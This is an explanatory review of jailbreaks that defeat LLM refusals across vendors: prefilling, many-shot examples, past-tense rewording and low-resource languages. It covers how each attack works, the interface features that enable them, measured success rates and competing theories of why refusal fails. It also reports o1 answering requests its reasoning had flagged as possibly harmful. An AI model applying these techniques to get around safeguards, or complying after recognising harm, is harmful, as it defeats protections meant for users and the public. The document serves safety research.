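# Refusal failures shared by open and proprietary language models, and what they reveal about how refusal works

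## How models are trained to refuse and what an outside tester can observe

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train the models they offer to the public to treat some requests as harmful and decline them, such as requests for help with weapons, fraud or malware. A refusal is a reply that declines such a request. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply with a request it would refuse if a user asked directly.

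Four simple jailbreaks work on models from competing developers and, unlike some others, don't take a long automated search to find. A tester can write the opening of the model's reply for it (prefilling), fill the context with examples of an assistant that complies (many-shot jailbreaking), put the request into the past tense, or translate it into a low-resource language, which has little text in the model's training data. These jailbreaks work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on proprietary models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's product or programming interface. Because separately built products fail under the same changes, the failures are evidence about what refusal training does to models in general.

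### From predicting text to answering questions

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If x is the input and y the reply, with y₁ its first token and y_T its last, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

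π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In autoregressive generation, the model writes a reply one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on every token before it. The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same request can draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A word that a tester inserts at the start of the reply affects the later tokens just as a word the model generated would. The model also receives the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies as one long sequence, with special marker tokens separating the speakers.

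A base model has been trained only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated fragments about executive orders, internet gambling and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which was also trained to follow instructions, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

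The best-known recipe for turning a pretrained language model into one that follows instructions is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, labelers write good replies to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those replies given the tokens before it. Next, labelers rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any reply a single score. In the last step, the language model generates its own replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The rankings and this last step together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human evaluators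 preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert stresses that fine-tuning works token by token towards one given reply, while RLHF works on whole replies and also shows the model which ones to avoid.

Developers train models to refuse using the same methods with different data. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) describes adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning set. The preference stage can also reward declining over complying. Researchers call the resulting model "aligned" to distinguish it from its base model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of them and the aligned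 version for none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the aligned version.

So refusal is a learned shift in probabilities, and the training data cannot include every wording of every harmful request. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, developers depend on the model generalizing from a few examples of each kind of request. Few training replies begin harmfully and then refuse, because people writing demonstrations have no natural reason to produce them, as Qi and colleagues observe. RLHF does little to fill this gap, because it scores only replies that the model itself generates, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize. The resulting refusals are highly uniform. On the same 330 instructions, the aligned Llama-2-7B began with one of two stock phrases 96.1%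 of the time.

### What a tester can reach

In a chat window, a tester types messages and reads replies. The company's software supplies the rest of the model's input, including earlier turns and any standing instructions placed before the conversation (the system prompt). A chat window is enough to test requests written in the past tense or in a low-resource language, since both change only the user's message.

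A programming interface, or API, lets the caller control more of the sequence. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, each request contains the conversation so far, including the assistant's messages. Anthropic's *Create a Message* also has the caller supply the earlier turns of both speakers. Developers normally send back what the model wrote, but they can also write the assistant's messages themselves. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on this when it presents its examples as earlier turns. A chat window user could paste an invented dialogue into one message, but the model would receive it as a single user turn, which may have a different effect.

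Testers can prefill a reply only where the interface allows it. On Claude models that support prefilling, a request can end with an unfinished assistant message, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the feature for ordinary purposes such as enforcing an output format or skipping preambles. By October 2025, Anthropic had excluded prefilling from extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. The software vendor Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefilling. A prefilled request to a model without support now returns an error. An old prefilling result on a Claude model may therefore describe an attack that callers can no longer attempt on its successors. The lack of support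 does not show whether those successors would resist the attack.

Some interfaces also return token probabilities. OpenAI defines a data object that holds the log-probabilities of a token and its top alternatives, although support for individual features varies by model. A tester can use these numbers to distinguish a refusal that had a 99% chance of starting as it did from one that had a 60% chance, even when the text is the same.

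Downloaded weights remove all these limits. The tester runs the model, controls every token in the sequence, reads the full probability distribution at every step, and can inspect or change the computation itself or train the model further. (A few proprietary models allow further training too, through a paid service that keeps the weights hidden.)

| Access | What the tester controls | What the tester sees | Changes within reach |
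|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Own messages | Text of the reply | Past tense, low-resource language |
| API with editable history | Earlier turns of both speakers | Text, sometimes token probabilities | The above, and many-shot jailbreaking with inserted turns |
| API that also accepts prefill | Also the first tokens of the reply | As above | All four |
| Full weights | Every token and every parameter | All probabilities and internal values | All four, and changes to the model itself |

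### Blocks that do not come from the model

A proprietary service usually includes more than a model. The company may also run a separate classifier that screens the user's input or the model's output and stops the exchange when it detects a violation. The user may then see what looks like a refusal, even if the model was about to comply or never received the request.

An API caller can sometimes tell whether the model or other software blocked a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three cases. If a classifier intervenes while the reply is being sent, the reply ends and the API gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. If the model itself declines, the caller gets ordinary text. A tester who lumps these cases together attributes other software's interventions to the model, and someone using a chat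 window may be unable to tell them apart. API users can also encounter filters, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did on the inputs to OpenAI's o1 models.

Testers can therefore learn more about a proprietary model from a successful attack than from a failed one. A success means that both the model and the filter, if there is one, let the request through, whereas a failure may be due to the filter alone. Comparing a bare open-weight model with a filtered service partly measures the filter, and an attack that stops working after an update may have been blocked by a new classifier while the model itself stayed the same.

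### How testers count a success

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge finds the model complied with, given a stated number of attempts. Changing the requests, the judge or the number of attempts can change the result.

Testers take their requests from a fixed list, which varies between studies. Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, the set of 330 instructions mentioned above, which covers 11 kinds of harmful use. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, in 10 categories. Research teams are too small to read thousands of replies, so they normally use another language model with written criteria, or a simple set of rules, to judge them.

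An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge. The past-tense attack was tested on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with up to 20 attempts per request. For the same attack and model, the success rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 65% with Llama-3 70B and 73% with a rule-based heuristic. GPT-4 was told to rate each reply from 1 to 10 for how fully it violated guidelines and carried out the task. Llama-3 70B had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and its criteria required specific harmful details, so a reply that merely agreed to help counted as safe. Rule-based heuristics typically search for stock refusal phrases and can mistake an unusually worded refusal for compliance. That may be why the heuristic found a 13% success rate on direct requests to GPT-4o, while the two model judges found 1%.

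Changing the judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. With GPT-4 as judge, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini appeared more vulnerable to past-tense requests than Google's Gemma-2 9B (82% versus 74%), but with Llama-3 70B as judge, Gemma appeared more vulnerable (51% versus 41%). Small differences between models, or between studies that use different judges, therefore deserve little weight. The increase on GPT-4o from direct to past-tense requests deserves more weight because it is at least 60 percentage points under each of the three judges.

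The number of attempts matters about as much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion counted a request as a success if any one of the 20 replies was unsafe. After a single attempt GPT-4o's rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was 57%, and repetition supplied the remaining 31 points. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

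If p were 0.57 for every request, at least one of 20 attempts would almost always succeed. The measured 88% implies that requests differ a good deal, with many succeeding within a few attempts and some failing all 20. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it would report a false success for about 18% of requests whose 20 replies are all harmless.

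### Terms for what happens inside a model

Researchers who have a model's full weights can study refusal before it appears as text. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the sequence, and later layers build on the results of earlier ones. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so researchers can measure how far apart two activations are and in what direction they differ.

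A linear probe tests whether an activation carries some piece of information. Researchers collect activations h for inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the sign of w · h + b predicts the label. If the probe also works on inputs outside its training set, the information is present in a simple form, but the probe cannot show whether the model uses it.

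To settle that, researchers change the model's activations and watch what it writes. A direction in activation space is a vector r of length 1, and h · r measures how far an activation h extends along it. Researchers often find a candidate direction by subtracting the average activation for one group of inputs from the average for another. They can then remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h · r)r, or add a multiple of r to h. A direction is called a refusal direction if removing it suppresses refusal and adding it causes refusal.

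The remaining tool, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes, for example the next-token probabilities of an aligned model and of its base model after the same text:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as Q assigns less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Suppose a reply could open in only two ways, with a refusal or an answer. If the aligned model refuses with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If the base model refuses with probability 0.8 instead, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Computing the divergence at each position in a reply shows how much training changed the model's predictions there. An exact calculation requires both models' probabilities for the whole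 vocabulary, so it isn't possible through an interface that returns only the top few alternatives.

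## The rival explanations and what each one predicts

There are six main hypotheses about why models stop refusing. They come from different research groups, and more than one can be true because they often concern different stages of the same process. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as still insufficiently understood and builds on two prominent hypotheses from 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

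### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two faults in how developers train models. A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a single request can bring these goals into conflict. Under the hypothesis of competing objectives, a jailbreak works by making the other goals weigh against refusal. One of the paper's attacks instructs the model to begin its reply with a given enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless on its own, so instruction training favours obeying it. Once the phrase is there, pretraining favours continuing with an answer, because a refusal seldom follows an eager opening in ordinary text.

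Wei and colleagues locate the conflict in the quantity that training maximizes. For InstructGPT, it has roughly this form:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to input x, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and z is a passage of pretraining text. The β term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and the γ term rewards it for predicting ordinary text. The model is therefore under pressure to remain a good text predictor even while it learns to refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or dataset would probably not remove that pressure.

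Under mismatched generalization, jailbreaks work because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often understand and answer a kind of input on which it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with requests in Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the code. This type of jailbreak therefore works only if the model can understand the disguised request, so new weaknesses may appear as models improve.

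The study tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 requests from the developers' own adversarial testing. The researchers labelled the replies by hand. To check their explanation of the opening-phrase attack, they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, and success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Forbidding typical refusal wording succeeded on 25% of requests, while reversing those rules succeeded on none. Both comparisons match what competing objectives predicts, but the fall from 22% to 6% is a difference of only five requests out of 32. The opening-phrase attack also never worked on Claude v1.3.

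Combinations of simple attacks did far better, reaching 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. They exploited both faults at once, so we can't tell from their success which fault mattered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also uses combined attacks to test mismatched generalization. Its premise is that changes a model withstands one at a time may together take a request outside what safety training covered. Successful attacks support that explanation only if none of the combined changes also works through competing objectives.

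Mismatched generalization is also easy to apply after the fact. Unless researchers know what the refusal training contained, they can explain any successful jailbreak by saying that the training didn't cover it. The *Domain-Based Taxonomy* tries to make the idea more precise by sorting the domains of language that training covers. Outsiders rarely know what a proprietary model's refusal training contained, and Wei and colleagues call their own evidence on GPT-4 and Claude "indirect confirmation".

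### Shallow alignment and in-context conditioning

Qi and colleagues proposed shallow alignment in the same 2024 paper that compared aligned models with their base versions. By their definition, a model is shallowly aligned if safety training changed its predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, the KL divergence between the two models at position k is

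D_k = D( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) )

Shallow alignment means that D_k is large for the first few values of k and then drops. After that point, the aligned model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would. So once a reply gets past its opening without a refusal, the model should go on to give the harmful answer, whether a tester wrote the opening or random sampling produced it. A deeply aligned model could still stop after beginning a harmful answer.

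Qi and colleagues relate this idea to Zhou and colleagues' earlier Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, according to which fine-tuning mainly changes the style of a model's responses.

In-context conditioning grew out of work on many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues identified. Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters. For instance, a model that sees several English words paired with their French translations will translate the next word. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) attributes the jailbreak to this ability, which overrides safety training once the context holds enough examples of an assistant complying.

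Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, give the idea a mathematical form. They argue that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Take a simplified case with only two possible assistants, one that complies with harmful requests and one that refuses. The odds on the complying assistant after n examples are

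odds after n examples = prior odds × Lⁿ

where L is how many times likelier each example is to come from the complying assistant than from the refusing one. Suppose safety training has pushed the prior odds down to one in a million, and L is 2. Twenty examples then bring the odds to about even. If further training cut the prior odds by another factor of a thousand, an attacker would need only about ten more examples. (The law that Arora and colleagues fit also has a term for how efficiently the model learns from each example.) On this account, safety training makes the complying assistant improbable without removing it. Success should rise predictably with the number of examples, as it does when the examples teach something harmless.

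### The refusal direction and the separate filter

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single refusal direction in the internals of each of 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. They caution that the result may not extend to proprietary models, and they leave open what the direction represents, which could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

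This hypothesis concerns how a model carries out a refusal. It predicts that when a change of wording or language gets past refusal, the refusal direction will be weaker in the model's activations than it is for the plain request. It doesn't predict which attacks will work, because it doesn't specify which inputs will fail to trigger a refusal.

Prefilling complicates this because words inserted at the start of the reply can't alter the activations over the user's request. These models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so any refusal signal present before the reply began is still there. If prefilling works, something must change at the reply's tokens, and a full account of refusal would need measurements there. *HARC* (2026) extends the search for such directions to reply tokens because a model may still represent a request as harmful while generating,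 even after a jailbreak has bypassed refusal.

The separate-filter explanation applies only to services that run a filter, and it predicts that an attack's success on those services depends on what the filter can recognise. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter less capable than the model may miss requests that the model can interpret. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. The same reasoning extends to a language that the model processes better than the filter does.

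### Predictions for the four attacks

The table gives each hypothesis's prediction about whether the attack will succeed on a model that refuses the plain request. "No prediction" means the hypothesis is compatible with either result.

| Hypothesis | Prefilling | Many-shot jailbreaking | Past tense | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | Success | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
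| Competing objectives | Success | Success | No prediction | No prediction |
| Mismatched generalization | Failure if only the request counts as input, success if the reply's opening counts too | Success if refusal training lacked such contexts | Success if refusal training lacked past-tense requests | Success if refusal training lacked the language and the model understands it |
| In-context conditioning | Success | Success, rising with the number of examples | No prediction | No prediction |
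| Refusal direction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Separate filter | Failure | Failure | No prediction | Success if the filter reads the language worse than the model does |

Some of these entries extend a hypothesis beyond its original statement. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write messages but couldn't alter the conversation history, so they didn't test prefilling or inserted turns. Their argument also applies to these methods, because a complying opening makes refusal an unlikely continuation whether the model wrote it on request or a tester inserted it, and a long run of complying replies has a similar effect. They did list translation among the disguises that mismatched generalization covers. They also noted that developers claim safety training generalizes across languages, and urged caution about how far such generalization extends.

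Shallow alignment makes a firm prediction only for prefilling. It implies that a model that starts to answer a past-tense request will probably finish the answer, but it doesn't explain why changing the tense made the model comply from the first token. In-context conditioning explains prefilling because a complying opening is a small piece of evidence about which assistant is speaking. It explains little when the context holds only a single request and no examples.

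The entry for competing objectives and the past tense depends on how broadly the hypothesis is defined. *Generalization Limits* and the *Domain-Based Taxonomy* both define it broadly enough to include requests framed as educational. A past-tense request can resemble a history question, so the broad definition might predict success. The narrower definition requires a conflict with instruction-following or fluent continuation, and changing the tense creates no obvious conflict with either.

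The separate-filter explanation predicts that prefilling and many-shot jailbreaking will fail, assuming the classifier reads the whole input and covers the topic. Both attacks leave the harmful request in plain words, so such a classifier should find it. The explanation also predicts that requests in a low-resource language will succeed, but this requires the model itself to comply as well as the filter to miss the request.

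The hypotheses differ more sharply over what should happen when a developer changes the training:

- If shallow alignment explains prefilling, training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal should close that gap.
- If mismatched generalization explains the past tense, adding refusals of past-tense requests should close that one, and the repair need not extend to inputs that the new examples don't cover.
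- Under competing objectives, extra examples should help less, because the conflict remains in the objective.
- Under the simple Bayesian form of in-context conditioning, training that only lowers the prior odds should raise the number of examples an attacker needs without setting an upper limit.

A separate filter calls for another test, which is to run the same model without it.

### How several hypotheses can hold at once

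A model may need to recognise that a request is harmful before it refuses, but it could recognise the harm and still not refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these two steps in three open-weight chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last special token before the reply. The activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

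The researchers derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these groups. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. To test whether the directions had different effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the user's request could cause harm. For harmless requests, where the correct answer was "no", pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "yes", whereas pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "no". So the refusal direction could make a model decline a request without making it classify the request as harmful. *HARC* reports a similar separation in certain layers and finds the same structure in five model families.

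If recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, then mismatched generalization, the refusal direction and shallow alignment can all help explain the same failure. Suppose a model doesn't recognize a request in a low-resource language as harmful because safety training never covered that language. Activation along the refusal direction then stays weak, the model begins to comply from the first token, and because its alignment is shallow, nothing later in the reply returns it to refusing. A filter could also have been running and missed the request.

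Two hypotheses are rivals only when they explain the same step differently. Mismatched generalization explains many-shot jailbreaking by a gap in the refusal data, while in-context conditioning explains it by a general ability that developers want to keep. The two accounts of prefilling are harder to separate. Competing objectives attributes the harmful continuation to tendencies learned in pretraining, and shallow alignment attributes it to safety training that barely changed the model's predictions for later tokens. If safety training did barely change those predictions, they would still come mostly from pretraining, so the two accounts may be describing the same thing.

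### What a shared failure can show

A test result favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the two gave it different probabilities. If E is the result and H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, then

odds of H₁ to H₂ after E = odds before E × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

If two hypotheses predict a result with equal confidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result leaves their odds unchanged. Shallow alignment, competing objectives and in-context conditioning all predict that prefilling will succeed, so its success does little to decide between them. Success on every vendor's models would show that the failure is widespread, but it would still do little to identify the cause.

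Ackerman and Panickssery note that many-shot jailbreaking worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. They infer that it doesn't depend on any particular prompt format or training regimen and is a general phenomenon of models with sufficient size and context length. This breadth counts against explaining the failure by a quirk of one company's format, but less strongly against a cause that the companies share, such as similar refusal data or training recipes.

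In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) make the best published case for inferring that models share internals from the failures they share. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, taking ten replies to each resulting input. To measure how similarly two models represent harmless text, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 prompts with the nearest activations to each one in each model, and calculated how far the two models' sets of neighbours overlapped. Among very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

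Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They took three pairs of models, each pair drawn from different families, and trained one model (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data included none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests, but it did include the student's own refusals, so that the student would keep refusing. In one pair the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the trained student worked better on the unchanged teacher than those that had been strong against the student before training. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that safety training's failure to generalize isn't the whole explanation.

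This is good evidence that similar internals make shared failures likely. Shared failures are weaker evidence of similar internals, because some pairs of dissimilar models also shared failures. The training experiment suggests another cause of shared failures, since imitating a teacher model's harmless outputs was enough to bring the student's weaknesses closer to the teacher's. Two companies' models might therefore share weaknesses because they learned from overlapping text or from the outputs of a common third model. Imitation also made the models' representations more similar, but this change didn't follow the same course during training as the change in weaknesses. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of similar representations from other effects of copying.

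The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined how their three models internally represented requests that had already got past refusal. They classed a request as internally represented as harmful if its activations, averaged over the layers, were closer to those of known harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. The attacks added a machine-optimized string of tokens after the request, reworded it persuasively, or placed it inside a ready-made template.

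| Successful attack | Still registered as harmful in Llama 2 7B | In Llama 3 8B | In Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

Judged by the replies alone, every one of these cases was a successful jailbreak. Inside Llama 2, the request remained fully recognisable as harmful with the suffix, while most of the successful rewordings registered as harmless. The same kind of attack could also work differently in different models. Successful templates always left the request registering as harmful in Llama 3, but only about half the time in Qwen2. The exact percentages depend on the cutoff between harmful and harmless activations, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be the best one. They also didn't test prefilling, many-shot jailbreaking, past-tense requests or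 low-resource languages, so separate measurements are needed to tell whether those failures have the same internal cause across models.

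## Tests across vendors with requests moved into the past tense

Moving a request into the past tense changes only the user's message, and the model generates the whole reply itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran the most complete test in 2024, on models from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

### The 2024 test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, turning an instruction to produce something harmful into a question about how people had done it in the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewording and a new reply. The judges compared each reply with the original request.

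The tests covered eight chat models, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, early reasoning models that produce a long chain of thought before answering. One of the eight, R2D2, is a research model trained to withstand computer-optimized attack strings. The table gives success rates with GPT-4 as judge. The last column shows how far the past-tense rates fall under a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, judged by Llama-3 70B |
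|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |

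Putting requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate on every model, under both judges. Open-weight models had both the lowest and the highest rates, so whether a model's weights are open doesn't by itself predict how well it resists the attack. Llama-3 8B resisted best, but it was the only model run with a system prompt written to encourage refusals, which may partly explain its result.

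GPT-4o's resistance to an older attack didn't protect it from past-tense requests. With Llama-3 70B as judge, optimized strings that the JailbreakBench team had developed on the open Vicuna model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to GPT-4o. Putting requests in the past tense worked on 47% and 65%, respectively. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch later models against known attacks and still leave those models vulnerable to new ones. R2D2 seems to fit this pattern too, although it already complied with 23% of direct requests.

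### What repeated attempts reveal

The paper specifies 20 attempts for the reworded requests but doesn't give the number for the direct requests. The number matters because repeating a request raises the success rate even when the wording stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 replies to each unchanged request. The success rate reached 50% when a Qwen3 model judged the replies and 100% when they counted any reply without refusal keywords as a success.

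Comparing first attempts is therefore fairer. GPT-4o complied with 57% of past-tense requests on the first attempt and 1% of direct ones, so repetition can't explain most of the effect.

The later attempts show how much requests differ. If every request had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, the share that succeeded at least once would be

1 − 0.43² ≈ 82% after 2 attempts

1 − 0.43³ ≈ 92% after 3 attempts

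1 − 0.43²⁰ ≈ 100% after 20 attempts

If every attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance that a given request would fail all 20 times would be about one in 21 million. In the experiment, 12 of the 100 requests failed all 20 times. Even a request with a 14% chance of success per attempt would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

The results fit better with chances of success that range from high to very low across requests than with 88 equally easy requests and 12 that never succeed. If the 88 were equally easy, each would need a chance of about 65% to give 57 successes on the first attempt, and nearly all would have succeeded by the fifth. The measured curves often begin to level off only after about ten attempts. The 12 requests that failed in all 20 wordings might also have succeeded with more attempts. On a different set of 50 requests, GPT-4o complied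 with every one within 100 attempts.

### Past and future

As a control, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future. These worked less well than questions about the past on all ten models under the GPT-4 judge, but usually far better than direct requests. On R2D2, the gap between past and future was only four points, and questions about the future worked better under the other two judges.

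The future-tense control helps separate the effect of tense from that of the rest of the rewording. Both versions turn an instruction into a question about what people in general did or will do. On GPT-4o, the future-tense version raised the rate from 1% to 61%, and the past tense added another 27 points. Most of the increase on that model therefore doesn't depend on the past tense, although some of it may come from the extra attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 5% with the future tense and 53% with the past, so the past tense mattered much more than the question form.

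The paper's appendix repeats the past-tense instructions where it should give the instructions for writing future-tense questions, which makes the control harder to check. The large differences in the results suggest that the experiment itself used different instructions.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the gap between past and future tense. The refusal examples used in training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the future as more harmful than questions about the past. These explanations are compatible, since a model could have learned from its training data that historical questions are usually harmless. Most of them are, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to historians or journalists.

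The first explanation is a case of mismatched generalization, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion favour for the attack as a whole. In support, they report that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests once they had added such refusals to its training data. They also suggest that refusal training carries over between languages better than between tenses because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, whereas different tenses need different representations. They didn't measure any representations themselves. (Experiments on attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, have since looked for the tense effect inside open models.)

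### What the wording rules out

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, 53% for the past tense and 5% for the future tense, are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal is a plain keyword match. Changing the tense leaves most of a request's vocabulary in place, so a keyword match should refuse both versions about equally often.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took 265 cases in which newer models had refused a request and rewrote each request to ask for something harmless on the same topic. In 263 cases, the model answered the rewritten request on all four tries. Models that refused because of the topic's vocabulary would have kept refusing many of the rewritten requests.

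Individual words may still influence refusal. In the 2024 test, putting requests in the past tense worked almost every time on most models for malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud and deception, and government decisions. It worked consistently less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain more salient words, which often suffice to trigger a refusal whatever the tense.

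Another possible reason is that requests for harassment or disinformation may often ask for a finished text, while a question about how people did something in the past invites an explanation. The judge could then score the attempt as a failure even though the model never refused. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and worked best when the answer was general knowledge. The success rates alone can't distinguish between the two reasons, and the 100 requests cover ten categories, with only about ten in each.

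The results also show that a jailbreak can work without specifying how the model's reply should begin. Andriushchenko and Flammarion left out instructions to begin agreeably or avoid apologies, though they expected these to raise the success rate. Shallow alignment alone doesn't explain why the model began to comply without them.

### How harmful the answers were

Past-tense requests succeeded on the o1 models 84% and 78% of the time according to the GPT-4 judge, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion warn that many of the answers would have been of little use to an attacker. Some gave general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself, and others left out the detailed recipe. The success rates of 3% and 2% for direct requests also need careful interpretation, because OpenAI's input filter stopped many of those requests before they reached the model.

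OpenAI shows users a summary of o1's reasoning. In successful attacks, the summary typically described the request as possibly harmful, but o1 answered anyway because the question was historical. If the summaries are accurate, o1 detected the possible harm but misjudged how much detail a history question justified. That fits the second explanation of the gap between tenses better than the idea that o1 failed to recognize the subject.

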